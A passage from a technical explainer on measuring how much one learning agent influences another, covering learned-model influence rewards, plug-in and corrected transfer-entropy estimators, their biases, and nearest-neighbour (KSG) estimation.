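In the last row, the model predicts that B will usually do the opposite of A, but B usually copies A. The model-implied influence is still exactly right, because the formula depends only on how strongly B responds. The held-out influence, though, is far below zero.

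Jaques and colleagues warn that an inaccurate model would make the influence reward noisy. When B ignores A, the model's errors also bias the estimate upward. If the model's copying probability differs from 0.5 by a small $\varepsilon$, the model-implied influence is about $2\varepsilon^2$, whatever the sign of $\varepsilon$. Errors of 0.1 in both directions therefore don't cancel over thousands of steps, and the estimated influence averages 0.020 nats.

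This matters most when real influence is rare. In Jaques and colleagues' communication experiment, an agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10% of steps. Suppose the true influence is 0.193 nats in 10% of steps and zero in the rest, for an average of 0.019. If the model is off by 0.1 in the remaining 90%, those steps add 0.018 to the average, and nearly half of the total reward is spurious.

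An agent with only a model has a reason to prefer the noisier score from earlier, which uses only the action B took. That score, $\ln\,[q(b\mid a,z)/q(b\mid z)]$, averages to the held-out influence if the agent computes it before training on that step. However, the agent needs many steps to average out the noise. In the first row of the table, single steps score either 0.182 or −0.223, and it takes about 100 of them before the gap between +0.020 and −0.020 is as large as two standard errors.

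### Actions that A seldom takes

Held-out data can only test predictions about actions that A took. The influence formula also uses predictions about actions that A didn't take, and the training data may contain few examples of those. An action that A takes 1% of the time accounts for about 1% of the examples in the training loss, so the model can be badly wrong about that action and still have a low average loss.

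Suppose A goes left 99% of the time and B ignores A, going each way with equal probability. The model has learned B's probabilities correctly for when A goes left. But on the few occasions when A went right, B happened to go left more often, so the model now gives B a 0.8 probability of going left when A goes right. The estimated influence, averaged over A's policy, is only 0.002 nats. But each time A goes right, it receives a reward of 0.189 nats for an action that has no influence on B.

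Learned-model methods differ in how much weight they give to rare actions. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2023) weights all of A's actions equally and rewards agents for reaching situations in which they can influence one another, whichever action they then take. The measure builds on *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which used conditional mutual information to detect when a learning agent can affect other things in its environment.

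Du and colleagues train a network that takes A's state and action and predicts a normal distribution over B's next state, such as its position. They average the predictions over 64 sampled actions to get the distribution of B's next state when A's action is unknown. Another network estimates the mutual information.

They sample the actions uniformly because their training data come from a store of past experience produced by many versions of A's policy. They prove that the choice of distribution doesn't affect whether influence exists, as long as every action has a nonzero probability. It does affect the amount of influence, which fell in the two-action example when A went left more often. With uniform sampling, the estimate therefore reflects the influence A could have in a situation, even through actions it rarely takes.

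Uniform sampling gives more weight to errors in predicting the effects of rare actions, and it adds no data about those actions. In the example where A goes left 99% of the time, uniform sampling would raise the average estimated influence from 0.002 nats to 0.051, although the true influence is zero under either weighting.

Du and colleagues tested uniform sampling of A's actions in a game where five predators chase prey. The agents earned less reward when the method took A's actions from the stored data instead. They conclude that uniform sampling makes the influence estimates more accurate. But they compared rewards, and an estimate can help agents learn without being accurate. The test had no known value of influence to check the estimates against.

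### Near-deterministic policies

As A's policy becomes more predictable, its possible average influence shrinks and the data contain fewer examples of its alternative actions. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of A's actions. If A goes left 99% of the time, that entropy is 0.056 nats, so the average influence can't be higher than that even if B copies A perfectly. Jaques and colleagues gave their agents a small extra reward for keeping their choices random, a common practice in reinforcement learning. This also helps the MOA, because it keeps alternative actions in the training data.

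If B's policy is nearly deterministic, the logarithm can turn a small error in the model's probabilities into a large error in estimated influence. Suppose B copies A's coin toss with probability 0.95 and the model predicts 0.999. The true influence is 0.495 nats, but the model-implied influence is 0.685. Held-out influence is only 0.347, because the score is −6.2 each time B fails to copy A.

A short test may not include any such failure. B copies A in all ten rounds about 60% of the time, and the held-out score is then 0.692 nats, which would seem to confirm the model. Held-out influence is a lower bound only on average, and when B rarely departs from its usual response, that average depends on those few departures.

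### Measuring the effect on returns

Pieroth, Fitch and Belzner (2024), in *Detecting Influence Structures in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid predicting B's actions altogether. They ask how much A can change the rewards that B goes on to receive. Let $Q_B(s,a)$ be B's expected future reward, relative to its long-run average, after the agents take the joint action $a$ in state $s$. A's impact on B is the difference between the best and the worst that A could do for B while everyone else's actions stay the same:

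$$U_{A\to B}(s,a) = \max_{a_A} Q_B(s,a_A,a_{-A}) - \min_{a_A} Q_B(s,a_A,a_{-A}).$$

Here $a_A$ is A's action and $a_{-A}$ are the actions of the others. The total impact measurement (TIM) is the average of $U$ over all the states and actions that occur, and the state impact measurement (SIM) is the average over the actions in one state.

The result is in units of reward and measures how A affects B's reward, whereas the measures in nats describe how A affects B's behavior. If A takes a coin that B was about to collect, A has a large impact on B's reward even if B carries on exactly as before. A can also change B's behavior without changing B's reward, as with the algebra and geometry plans. B can learn $Q_B$ from its own rewards if it sees everyone's actions, so the method suits an agent that wants to know who affects it. A would have to see B's rewards to measure its own impact.

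Pieroth and colleagues' method doesn't require recorded data on counterfactual actions, which they present as an advantage. But it takes the maximum and minimum over actions that A didn't take, and the learned value function has to supply the values of those actions. Poor coverage is therefore as much of a problem here as it is for the MOA.

What they do have is an error bound. If $\hat Q_B$ is the learned value function, then

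$$\big|\mathrm{TIM} - \widehat{\mathrm{TIM}}\big| \le 2\,\max_{s,a}\big|Q_B(s,a) - \hat Q_B(s,a)\big|.$$

This bound holds because the maximum over A's actions can be wrong by at most the largest error in the value function, and so can the minimum. Pieroth and colleagues note that the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues has no comparable guarantee. But the bound depends on the worst error in any state, including errors about actions that A almost never takes. Pieroth and colleagues also prove that the estimate converges if the value function does, assuming that the agents' policies give every action some probability in every state. The limit is the impact implied by the final value function, so it is only as accurate as that function.

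Errors also push the estimate upwards when A's actions make no difference to B. The true values are then all equal, so any error opens a gap between the highest and lowest learned values. Suppose A has five actions and the learned values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The estimated impact is then 0.23 on average, and it grows with the number of actions.

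Pieroth and colleagues saw this bias in experiments on small random environments with five agents, five states and two actions per agent, where they could calculate the true values exactly. Over 50 seeds with fixed policies, the error shrank steadily as the agents gathered data. But the remaining error was largest when the fewest agents affected one another, because the estimates for unconnected pairs should have been exactly zero.

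Another experiment used a game in which three agents collect coins on a grid. Agent 1 can make both other agents lose points by taking their coins, agent 2 can do this only to agent 3, and agent 3 can't do it to anyone. The estimated impacts showed the same pattern, although the game was too large to compute the true values.

### Partners that keep learning

All these estimates treat B's policy as fixed, but B is also learning in most of the experiments. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls this policy drift: every agent keeps updating its policy, so the recorded interactions don't come from one stable set of policies.

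A model trained on old data can miss recent changes. Suppose B used to copy A with probability 0.8 but has stopped responding to A, and now matches A's action half the time by chance. A model trained on equal amounts of old and new data would estimate a copying probability of 0.65, which implies an influence of 0.046 nats when the current influence is zero. Training only on recent data would fix this, but would leave even fewer examples of A's rare actions.

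Drift can also make influence appear between agents that have never affected each other, because the stage of training acts as a hidden common cause of their actions. Suppose B ignores A throughout, but each goes left 90% of the time early in training and only 10% of the time later. If the model trains on equal amounts of data from both periods and can't distinguish them, it learns that B matches A with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which gives an estimated influence of 0.222 nats over the pooled data.

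Held-out data from the same pool would also give 0.222 nats, because it contains the same false pattern. On fresh data from the later period, the held-out influence would be −0.079, which exposes the error. An agent whose partner is learning should therefore test its model on the partner's newest actions before training on them. Sampling A's actions uniformly, as in Du and colleagues' method, doesn't help here, because the trained model already contains the false pattern.

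Several recent methods deal with partners that change, though they aim to help an agent act well, not to measure its influence. In *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), each agent fits private models of the others from public observations, freezes them while it improves its own policy for a number of steps, then refits them and repeats. This gives the agent a stable target in each round, but its estimates of how others respond become outdated between refits.

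Other methods try to detect when a partner changes, or to describe the change more simply. The algorithm in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) restarts its learning as needed, without knowing in advance how many times the opponent will switch policies. Restarting works better for an opponent that switches once and then stays the same than for one that drifts a little every day. *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity* (2026) describes the other agent by a set of behavioural parameters, such as how aggressive it is, and holds the rest of the environment fixed. If this description is right, the learning agent only has to update those parameters when its partner changes, not the whole model.

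*CooT* (2025) trains an agent to infer its partner's habits from recent episodes of the cooking game Overcooked. When the experimenters suddenly replaced the partner with one that had different preferences, the agent took 3.67 episodes on average, and never more than six, to reach its normal reward with the new partner. An influence estimate might take longer to recover, because an agent can earn a high reward without knowing how its partner would have responded to actions the agent never tried.

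Pieroth and colleagues prove that TIM and SIM vary continuously with the agents' policies, so a small enough policy update changes the true impact only slightly. In their random environments, the estimation error kept falling while the agents were learning, though more slowly than with fixed policies. Many small updates can still add up to a large change in the true impact, so an old estimate can end up far from the current value.

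B may also be modelling A, which complicates the estimate. If B bases its policy on what it expects A to do, a change in A's policy will eventually change B's policy. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* describes the resulting regress, in which A has to model B's guesses about A. The influence reward leaves out the change in B's policy, since it measures how B's next action responds to A under a fixed policy. Jaques and colleagues mention an earlier method, LOLA, in which agents model how their own policies affect what the others learn.

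## How far do short records overstate influence?

An analyst who has only a log can estimate influence without training a network, by counting how often each combination of actions occurs and treating the frequencies as probabilities. This plug-in estimator overstates influence on average. When actions are discrete, we can calculate the approximate excess. If A and B have two actions each and the analyst conditions on B's last action, it is about $1/N$ nats, where $N$ is the number of steps in the record. With nine actions each, it is about $288/N$ nats.

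### Why counting finds influence between independent agents

Suppose A and B each choose left or right by tossing a fair coin for 100 rounds, ignoring each other. A goes left in 50 rounds and right in 50. B happens to go left in 27 of the rounds where A went left and in 23 of the rounds where A went right. The plug-in estimator takes B's probability of going left to be 0.54 when A goes left and 0.46 when A goes right, and gives an influence of 0.003 nats. The estimate is positive whenever the two frequencies differ, whichever is larger, so averaging over many records doesn't cancel these chance errors, just as it doesn't cancel the errors of a learned model.

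*Inferring Information Flow in Spike-train Data Sets using a Trial-Shuffle Method* (2018) explains the bias through entropy. The entropy of a two-way choice is a concave function of its probability $p$. Estimates of $p$ scatter around the true value, so by Jensen's inequality the entropies calculated from them are, on average, lower than the true entropy. A short record therefore makes B look more predictable than it is.

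Transfer entropy from A to B is B's entropy given its own past, minus B's entropy given both pasts. A short record makes both entropy estimates too low. The second is too low by more, because including A's past splits the same record into more situations, with fewer observations of each. The estimated transfer entropy is therefore too high.

### The leading bias

Consider one situation that occurs $n$ times, in which B has $K_B$ possible actions. Expanding the entropy around the true probabilities $p_b$ gives the average error of the estimate:

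$$\mathrm{E}\,\hat H - H \approx -\frac{1}{2}\sum_b \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_b)}{p_b} = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_b \frac{1-p_b}{n} = -\frac{K_B-1}{2n}.$$

The error depends on the number of possible actions but not on their probabilities. The estimator weights this situation by its share of the record, $n/N$, which turns the error into $-(K_B-1)/(2N)$, so a rare situation contributes as much bias as a common one.

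Let $S$ be the number of conditioning states, meaning the different pasts that B could have. Without A's action there are $S$ situations, and with it there are $S K_A$. Subtracting one total error from the other gives

$$\mathrm{E}\,\hat T - T \approx \frac{(K_A-1)(K_B-1)\,S}{2N}.$$

With two actions per agent and one step of memory, $K_A$, $K_B$ and $S$ are all 2 and the bias is $1/N$. At 100 steps that is 0.01 nats, half the true influence on an agent that copies 60% of the time. In the earlier ten-round example, the only unknown was how often B copied A, and the same expansion gives a bias of $1/(2N)$, or 0.05 nats, close to the actual 0.057.

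When each agent has nine actions, the bias is 8 × 8 × 9 / (2N), or $288/N$, which is still 0.029 nats after 10,000 steps. Two such agents that ignore each other would then appear to have as much influence as two coin-tossing agents, one of which copies the other 62% of the time.

Chen and colleagues test influence by replacing a message and letting the team continue. Their test has the same problem, with far fewer observations. Suppose they try four alternative messages, run four continuations of each, and record only whether the final answer is right. The bias is then 3 × 1 × 1 / (2 × 16), or 0.094 nats, while the maximum possible influence is 0.693 nats. The formula is only rough with so few runs. When the message has no effect on whether the team is right, the estimate averages 0.120 nats if the team is right half the time and 0.057 nats if it is right 95% of the time.

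Chen and colleagues argue that the estimate remains informative because influence on the reward is at most the influence on the text. This bound doesn't help when the message has no effect, because both influences are then zero but the estimate is still positive on average.

The bias also depends on direction if the agents have different numbers of actions. If A has two and B has nine, the bias is $36/N$ from A to B but only $8/N$ from B to A. An analyst who compares the two estimates to find out which agent leads will tend to pick A, even if neither affects the other.

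An upward bias does less harm when the aim is to show that there is no dependence. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) uses plug-in conditional mutual information to monitor a model during training, and presents the positive bias as an advantage over methods that can miss dependence. Because the estimate is too high on average, a low value is conservative evidence of little dependence. If the aim is instead to show that A influences B, the bias favours that conclusion.

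### The bias as a test statistic

Barnett and Bossomaier (2012), in *Transfer Entropy as a Log-likelihood Ratio*, found the same bias in a different way. They showed that plug-in transfer entropy compares how well two models fit B's actions, one with A's past and one without. The model with A's past can always fit the record at least as well, because it can give A's past no weight, and in practice it also fits some of the noise.

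When the true transfer entropy is zero and the record is long, $2N$ times the estimate follows a chi-square distribution. This is the distribution of the sum of $d$ squared standard normal variables, and its mean is $d$. Here $d$ is the number of extra probabilities that the larger model has to estimate. If the analyst uses $k$ steps of memory for both agents,

$$d = (K_B-1)\,K_B^{\,k}\,(K_A^{\,k}-1),$$

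and the average estimate is $d/(2N)$. With one step of memory this is the formula above. If the influence is real, a shifted chi-square distribution applies and the average excess is still $d/(2N)$.

Barnett and Bossomaier checked the result on two agents with two actions each, simulating 100,000 records at each of several lengths. B ignored A in one version and matched A's last action 70% of the time in the other, for a true influence of 0.082 nats. In both versions, A matched B's last action 80% of the time. As the records grew longer, the estimates of A's influence on B approached the predicted distribution, faster when B ignored A.

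The derivation allows successive steps to depend on one another, but it assumes that the agents' policies are stable and that $k$ steps are enough to cover what B responds to.

### Longer memory, finer bins and more agents

Each extra step of memory multiplies the number of possible pasts of both agents, so the bias grows exponentially with memory length. Conditioning on a third agent to rule out a common cause increases the bias further, because it multiplies the number of conditioning states by the number of possible pasts of that agent.

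Continuous quantities such as speed or position raise a similar difficulty, because an analyst has to sort them into bins to count them, and each bin then acts as a separate action. With $r$ bins for each agent and one step of memory, the bias is $(r-1)^2 r/(2N)$, which grows roughly eightfold each time the number of bins doubles. The table gives the leading bias in nats for several choices.

| Actions or bins per agent | Steps of memory | Other agents conditioned on | Leading bias | At 10,000 steps |
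|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/N | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 28/N | 0.003 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 496/N | 0.050 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 18/N | 0.002 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | 1,800/N | 0.18 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 288/N | 0.029 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 2,592/N | 0.26 |
| 9 | 2 | 0 | 25,920/N | 2.59 |

The last value is impossible. B has nine actions, so A's past can't reduce uncertainty about B's next move by more than ln 9, or 2.20 nats.

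A longer record always helps if the memory length stays the same. *Concentration of empirical entropy and transfer entropy for non-regular chains* (2026) notes that plug-in entropy then converges to the right value, because the frequencies converge and entropy depends continuously on them. But some agents respond to events arbitrarily far back. An analyst who adds steps of memory to capture this needs an exponentially longer record to keep the bias from growing. If each agent has two actions and the analyst uses eight steps of memory, the record must be more than three million steps long to get the leading bias below 0.01 nats.

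Coarse bins don't solve the problem either, because they discard detail that may reflect the influence. Barnett and Bossomaier warn that binned estimates may not move steadily towards the correct value. Nearest-neighbour estimators avoid bins but have their own biases.

### When most combinations never occur

The formula assumes that the record contains several examples of every possible combination. With nine actions per agent and one step of memory, there are 729 combinations of B's next action, B's last action and A's last action. A record of 100 steps contains at most 100 of them.

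If a situation occurs only once, B's single response has a frequency of 1 and the estimated entropy is zero. Entropy can't fall below zero, so the bias no longer grows as fast as the formula predicts. At 100 steps the formula gives 2.88 nats, again more than the maximum. If both agents choose uniformly at random among nine actions, the plug-in estimate at that length averages 1.19 nats, more than half the maximum, even though the agents act independently.

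The formula's value can also be too low. At 1,000 steps it is 0.288 nats, but the average estimate is 0.345, because the terms left out of the expansion are still too large to ignore. At 10,000 steps the two agree to within 2%.

Some combinations never occur, however long the record is. If B always stops at a red light, including "red light, B drives on" in the formula overstates the bias. The formula should count only the actions B could take in each situation, but an analyst with only a log may not know which those are.

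### Subtracting the bias

The obvious correction is to calculate the leading term and subtract it. The formula above is in nats, so subtracting its result from a value in bits without first dividing by ln 2 removes only about 70% of the bias. The Miller–Madow correction, which goes back to a 1955 paper by George Miller, adds $(m-1)/(2N)$ to each entropy estimate separately, where $m$ is usually the number of different outcomes in the record. Chen and colleagues applied this correction to their estimates of influence on the final answer.

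Stefano Panzeri and Alessandro Treves use the same leading term but pay more attention to how many outcomes are possible. *Information-theoretic analyses of neural data to minimize the effect of researchers' assumptions* (2022) applies their correction and points out that the number of observed outcomes is only a lower bound on the possible number. A Bayesian procedure can estimate the possible number from the record. The approximation needs at least as many samples as there are possible outcomes.

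This matters a lot in short records. The next table shows the average estimate, in nats, for the two independent nine-action agents. One correction uses all nine possible actions, and the other uses only the combinations that appear in the record.

| Steps | Average plug-in estimate | Corrected with possible actions | Corrected with observed combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.19 | −1.69 | 1.25 |
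| 1,000 | 0.345 | 0.057 | 0.150 |
| 10,000 | 0.029 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

At 100 steps, one correction removes far too much and the other, Miller–Madow, makes the estimate worse. Miller–Madow fails because some situations occur only once. Each of these has only one observed outcome, so $m-1$ is zero and the correction does not raise its entropy estimate, even though these estimates are the furthest below their true values. The correction does raise the other entropy, B's uncertainty given only its own past, so the difference between the two grows.

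The sign of the correction is also easy to get wrong. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) study planning by compressing a language model's internal states into discrete codes and counting how often pairs of codes occur together. Their appendix states that mutual information estimated from these counts is biased downward, so their correction raises an estimate that is already too high on average. The error probably had little effect on their results, because they mostly report uncorrected values, describe their samples as very large relative to the number of codes, and got almost the same values with a different estimator.

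One experiment by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues pairs a codebook of 1,024 entries with one of 64. If the model uses all of these codes, the formula gives a leading bias of about $32{,}000/N$ nats, so more than three million samples are needed to bring the bias below 0.01. However, the researchers only compare values within the same set-up. If the sample size and the numbers of codes are the same for every value, the leading bias raises them all equally, so it doesn't change their order.

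### Kirkley's reduced transfer entropy

In *Transfer entropy for finite data*, Kirkley (2025) changes the measure itself to account for the record's limited length. He bases his argument on a coding problem in which a sender transmits B's actions, in as short a message as possible, to a receiver who already knows the pasts on which those actions depend. For each of these pasts, the sender first states how many times B took each action, then the order in which the actions came.

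If the sender uses A's past as well as B's, there are more situations, and B's actions may vary less within each. The orders then take fewer bits to state, but the sender has to state more totals. Plug-in transfer entropy leaves out the bits needed for the totals, which are negligible in a long record but not in a short one. Reduced transfer entropy includes them, and measures how much A's past shortens the whole message.

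We can see the effect with a simple code of this kind. Suppose B has two actions and a situation occurs $n$ times, with B going left in $m$ of them. The total $m$ can be anything from 0 to $n$, so it costs $\ln(n+1)$ nats to state. There are $\binom{n}{m}$ possible orders, so the order costs

$$\ln\binom{n}{m} = \ln\frac{n!}{m!\,(n-m)!}.$$

In a record of 100 steps where A and B have two actions each, B's last action alone divides the record into two situations of about 50 steps each. Encoding the totals of B's actions in these situations takes 2 ln 51, or 7.9 nats. Adding A's last action gives four situations of about 25 steps each, and encoding the totals then takes 4 ln 26, or 13.0 nats. A's past is therefore worth including only if it shortens the encoding of the order of B's actions by more than 5.2 nats.

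If the agents are independent, accidental patterns save about 4.0 nats on average, but the whole message is still 1.2 nats longer with A's past than without it. The reduced value is therefore −0.012 nats per step, while plug-in transfer entropy averages +0.010 nats per step for the same agents.

This is why the reduced value can be negative even though true influence can't. A negative value means that describing B's behaviour separately for each of A's actions takes more information than it saves. Held-out influence can fall below zero for a similar reason. Zero therefore serves as a threshold for deciding whether a link is real, so there is no need to simulate surrogate data.

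But short records now tend to understate real influence. If B copies A with probability 0.8, the simple code gives about 0.17 nats per step at 100 steps, compared with a true value of 0.193 and a plug-in average of about 0.203. The code length for the totals grows only with the logarithm of the record's length, so its effect per step disappears as the record gets longer and the two measures converge.

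### Picking the largest estimate

The corrections so far apply to a pair of agents that the analyst chose in advance. She may instead estimate the influence between every pair and pick the largest value. Chance is likely to have raised that estimate, so picking it adds a further upward error.

Barnett and Bossomaier's distribution lets us calculate this error for independent agents. With two actions each and one step of memory, $d$ is 2, and the estimates follow an exponential distribution with mean $1/N$. The largest of $m$ independent estimates then averages

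$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{m}\Big).$$

Five agents make 20 pairs, counting each direction separately, and the sum is 3.6. A hundred agents make 9,900 pairs, and the sum is 9.8. The estimates for different pairs are nearly independent if all the agents toss fair coins and the record is long.

At 100 steps, the largest estimate among five such agents averages 0.036 nats, which is more than the true influence of 0.020 nats on an agent that copies 60% of the time. Subtracting the leading bias of 0.010 nats still leaves 0.026, because that correction suits a typical pair and is too small for the pair with the largest estimate.

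The same thing happens when an analyst tries many settings on one pair. She may not know how long B takes to respond, so she tries ten delays and keeps the one with the largest transfer entropy. If the agents are independent coin-tossers, her chosen estimate averages $2.9/N$. Searching over memory lengths or bin widths can inflate the estimate more, because settings with more combinations of values also have more bias and are more likely to give the largest estimate.

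Picking the largest of several estimates also overstates influence that is real. Suppose B copies A with probability 0.8 in each of twenty separate pairs, so that every true value is 0.193 nats. At 100 steps the estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.056 nats, and the largest averages about 0.31. Only 0.01 of the excess is plug-in bias, and the rest comes from selection. The selection error falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$, more slowly than the bias, which falls as $1/N$, so at 10,000 steps it is still about 0.010 nats, a hundred times the leading bias.

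An analyst can remove the selection error by using one part of the record to choose the pair and another part to estimate its influence. Splitting the record in half doubles the leading bias of the final estimate, but she can subtract that bias.

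## How do nearest-neighbour methods estimate transfer entropy in continuous spaces?

When agents' behaviour is recorded as continuous values, such as positions, speeds or prices, an analyst can estimate transfer entropy from the distances between those values, without sorting them into bins. The standard method is KSG, which Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger published in 2004. *Exact computation of Transfer Entropy with Path Weight Sampling* (Das and ten Wolde, 2025) compared KSG estimates with exact values in two simulated systems and found them 46% too high in one and 47% too low in the other.

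### Why bins fail

Binned values have the same problem as discrete actions, because each step of memory multiplies the number of combinations to count. With ten bins per number and five steps of memory for each agent, there are 100 billion combinations. A position on a plane takes two numbers, so even one step of memory for each agent gives a million.

Wider bins reduce the number of combinations but cause an error that more data can't remove. Suppose car A follows car B and matches its speed, while B ignores A. If the analyst knew B's last speed exactly, A's speed would add nothing to her prediction of B's next speed. But with binned data, she knows only that B was doing between 50 and 60. A's speed narrows this range because A has been matching B, so it improves her prediction. The binned estimate therefore shows influence from A to B, however long the record is.

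Lizier describes binning as simple and fast but likely to sacrifice accuracy, and recommends estimators that use the continuous values directly.

### From distances to entropy

A continuous quantity has a probability density, which is probability per unit of length, area or volume. Its entropy is

$$h(X) = -\int p(x)\,\ln p(x)\,dx.$$

The value depends on the units. Recording a speed in centimetres per second instead of metres per second adds ln 100, or 4.6 nats. This does no harm to transfer entropy, which combines four entropies in such a way that the units cancel:

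$$T_{A\to B} = h(b',b) + h(b,a) - h(b) - h(b',b,a).$$

Here $b'$ is B's next value, $b$ is B's past and $a$ is A's past.

Kozachenko and Leonenko published a way to estimate such entropies in 1987. It relies on the fact that points lie close together where the density is high. For each point $i$ in the record, the analyst finds the distance $r_i$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, where $k$ is a small number such as 4. If distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate, the points within $r_i$ fill a cube with sides of length $2r_i$. With $N$ points in $d$ dimensions, the estimate is

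$$\hat h = \psi(N) - \psi(k) + \frac{d}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln(2r_i).$$

The symbol $\psi$ stands for the digamma function. For whole numbers it is

$$\psi(n) = -0.577 + 1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac{1}{n-1},$$

which is slightly less than $\ln n$. For example, $\psi(4)$ is 1.256 and ln 4 is 1.386.

To see where the formula comes from, let $P_i$ be the probability that a new point would fall inside the cube around point $i$. If the density hardly varies within the cube, $P_i$ is the density multiplied by the volume, so

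$$-\ln p(x_i) \approx d\,\ln(2r_i) - \ln P_i.$$

Entropy is the average of the left-hand side. $P_i$ is unknown, but if the points are independent, the average of $\ln P_i$ is exactly $\psi(k)-\psi(N)$ for any density. Using $\ln k$ instead of $\psi(k)$ would shift the estimate by 0.13 nats when $k$ is 4. The only approximation is the assumption that the density is uniform inside each cube.

### One distance for all four spaces

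Estimating the four entropies separately and combining them works badly, as Wollstadt, Martínez-Zarzuela and colleagues (2014) explain in *Efficient Transfer Entropy Analysis of Non-Stationary Neural Time Series*. The four entropies belong to spaces with different numbers of dimensions, so the same $k$ gives cubes of very different sizes.

For example, take 1,000 points spread evenly, with each coordinate running from 0 to 1. A cube that holds four of them has sides of 0.004 in one dimension, 0.063 in two and 0.159 in three. The method therefore estimates the entropy of B's past at a much finer scale than the joint entropy of all three quantities, which it estimates from cubes about 40 times as wide. The density varies more inside the wider cubes, so the estimates have different errors, which add up instead of cancelling.

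KSG finds one distance for each point in the largest space and uses it in the smaller ones too. The version for transfer entropy works as follows:

1. Turn each moment in the record into a point with coordinates $b'$, $b$ and $a$.
2. For each point, find the distance $r_i$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, using all the coordinates.
3. Count the other points that lie closer than $r_i$ when only $b$ matters. Call this $n_b$. Count again using $b'$ and $b$ to get $n_{b'b}$, and using $b$ and $a$ to get $n_{ba}$.
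4. Put the counts into the formula below and average over all $N$ points.

$$\hat T_{A\to B} = \psi(k) + \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\psi(n_b+1) - \psi(n_{b'b}+1) - \psi(n_{ba}+1)\Big].$$

The distances cancel out of the formula when all four entropies use the same $r_i$. Each entropy contains $\ln(2r_i)$ once per dimension, so if $b'$, $b$ and $a$ are each one-dimensional, the coefficients of $\ln(2r_i)$ sum to 2 + 2 − 1 − 3 = 0. The $\psi(N)$ terms also cancel, leaving only the counts.

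Suppose $k$ is 4 and one point has 40 neighbours in B's past alone, 7 in B's next value and past, and 10 in both agents' pasts. Its contribution is

$$\psi(4)+\psi(41)-\psi(8)-\psi(11) = 1.256+3.701-2.016-2.352 = 0.590.$$

These counts mean that B's past looked much as it does now at 40 moments. At 7 of them B's next action was also similar, and at 10 of them A's past was similar. If A's past made no difference, about a quarter of the 7 (10 out of 40), or 1.75, should also match on A's past. The actual number is about 4, so moments that match on A's past are more likely to match on what B did next. The plain logarithm, ln (4/1.75), gives 0.83 nats. Using the digamma function instead, to correct for the small counts, gives 0.59 nats.

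The estimate averages the contributions of thousands of points, because a single point is weak evidence. If the counts had been 40, 20 and 20, we would have expected about 10 moments to match on everything, and the point's contribution would have been −1.08 nats.

KSG reduces but doesn't remove the mismatch between the four errors. The density can still vary inside a cube, and more along one coordinate than another. The $k$-th neighbour lies exactly at distance $r_i$ only in spaces that include the coordinate where it differs most from point $i$, so $\psi(n+1)$ is an approximation in the other spaces.

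### Settings that change the answer

True transfer entropy doesn't depend on how many neighbours the analyst looks for or on the units of the log, but the estimate does.

A larger $k$ makes the estimate less variable but requires wider cubes, in which the assumption of uniform density is less accurate. In the Kozachenko–Leonenko formula, raising $k$ from 1 to 4 reduces the standard deviation of the unknown $\ln P_i$ from about 1.28 to 0.53, but makes the cubes about 1.6 times as wide in three dimensions. Wollstadt and colleagues use four neighbours, as do Das and ten Wolde.

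Poor scaling can hide influence completely. Suppose the log gives A's position in millimetres and B's in kilometres. A's numbers are then so much larger that they alone determine which points count as near. Every other point lies within $r_i$ in B's coordinates, so $n_b$ and $n_{b'b}$ are both $N-1$, while $n_{ba}$ is $k-1$. The formula gives $\psi(k)+\psi(N)-\psi(N)-\psi(k)=0$. If A's numbers are far too small, A's position has no effect on which points count as near, and the formula again gives zero. A common precaution is to rescale every variable to a standard deviation of 1 before measuring distances.

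The choice of history is harder, because it changes what the analyst is estimating. Wollstadt and colleagues give the example of a pendulum at its lowest point, which could be standing still, swinging left or swinging right. The analyst can tell these cases apart by including the pendulum's position a moment earlier as well as its current one.

If B's history is too short to describe its state, A's past may supply the missing information, which then counts as transfer from A. Wibral and colleagues warn that this can produce false positives and even reverse the apparent direction of influence. A history that is too long adds dimensions, which widens the cubes and makes influence harder to detect. Wollstadt and colleagues choose the number and spacing of past values that best predict B's next value from similar moments in B's own past. Spacing the values out covers a longer period with fewer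 dimensions.

B may also take time to respond. If B reacts to what A did 45 milliseconds ago, looking only at what A did 1 millisecond ago may reveal little influence. Wollstadt and colleagues therefore try a range of delays for A's past while keeping B's past immediately before its next value. With exact probabilities, the transfer entropy is highest at the true delay. They tested the method on two simulated chaotic systems in which one affected the other after 45 milliseconds.

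| Data points | Delay with the highest estimate |
|---|---|
| 500 | 54 ms |
| 2,000 | 50 ms |
| 5,000 | 48 ms |
| 10,000 or 30,000 | within about 1 ms of the true value |

The errors at small sample sizes were all in the same direction. Keeping the largest value over many delays also inflates the estimated influence, as it does with count-based estimates.

The estimate also depends on the sampling rate. When a continuous process is sampled at a very high rate, B's next value almost equals its last one, and A's influence in a single step is tiny compared with the estimator's error. At a very low rate, A's effect on B may have faded before the next sample.

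Slow change also distorts the neighbour counts. A car's nearest neighbours in speed are usually its own speeds a fraction of a second earlier and later. These come from the same stretch of driving, so they aren't independent evidence of how B responds to A. Analysts therefore exclude neighbours that are too close in time. Das and ten Wolde exclude anything within the system's relaxation time, roughly how long its earlier state continues to affect it. In their nonlinear model, that was 6,000 simulation steps.

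### Pooling across episodes

All of these calculations pool different moments of a record, which assumes that the agents behave the same way throughout. If influence changes during an episode but the episode can be repeated, the analyst can instead look for nearest neighbours only among points from the same moment in different episodes, such as step 50 of each run. German Gómez-Herrero and colleagues proposed this approach, and Wollstadt and colleagues made it fast enough for practical use.

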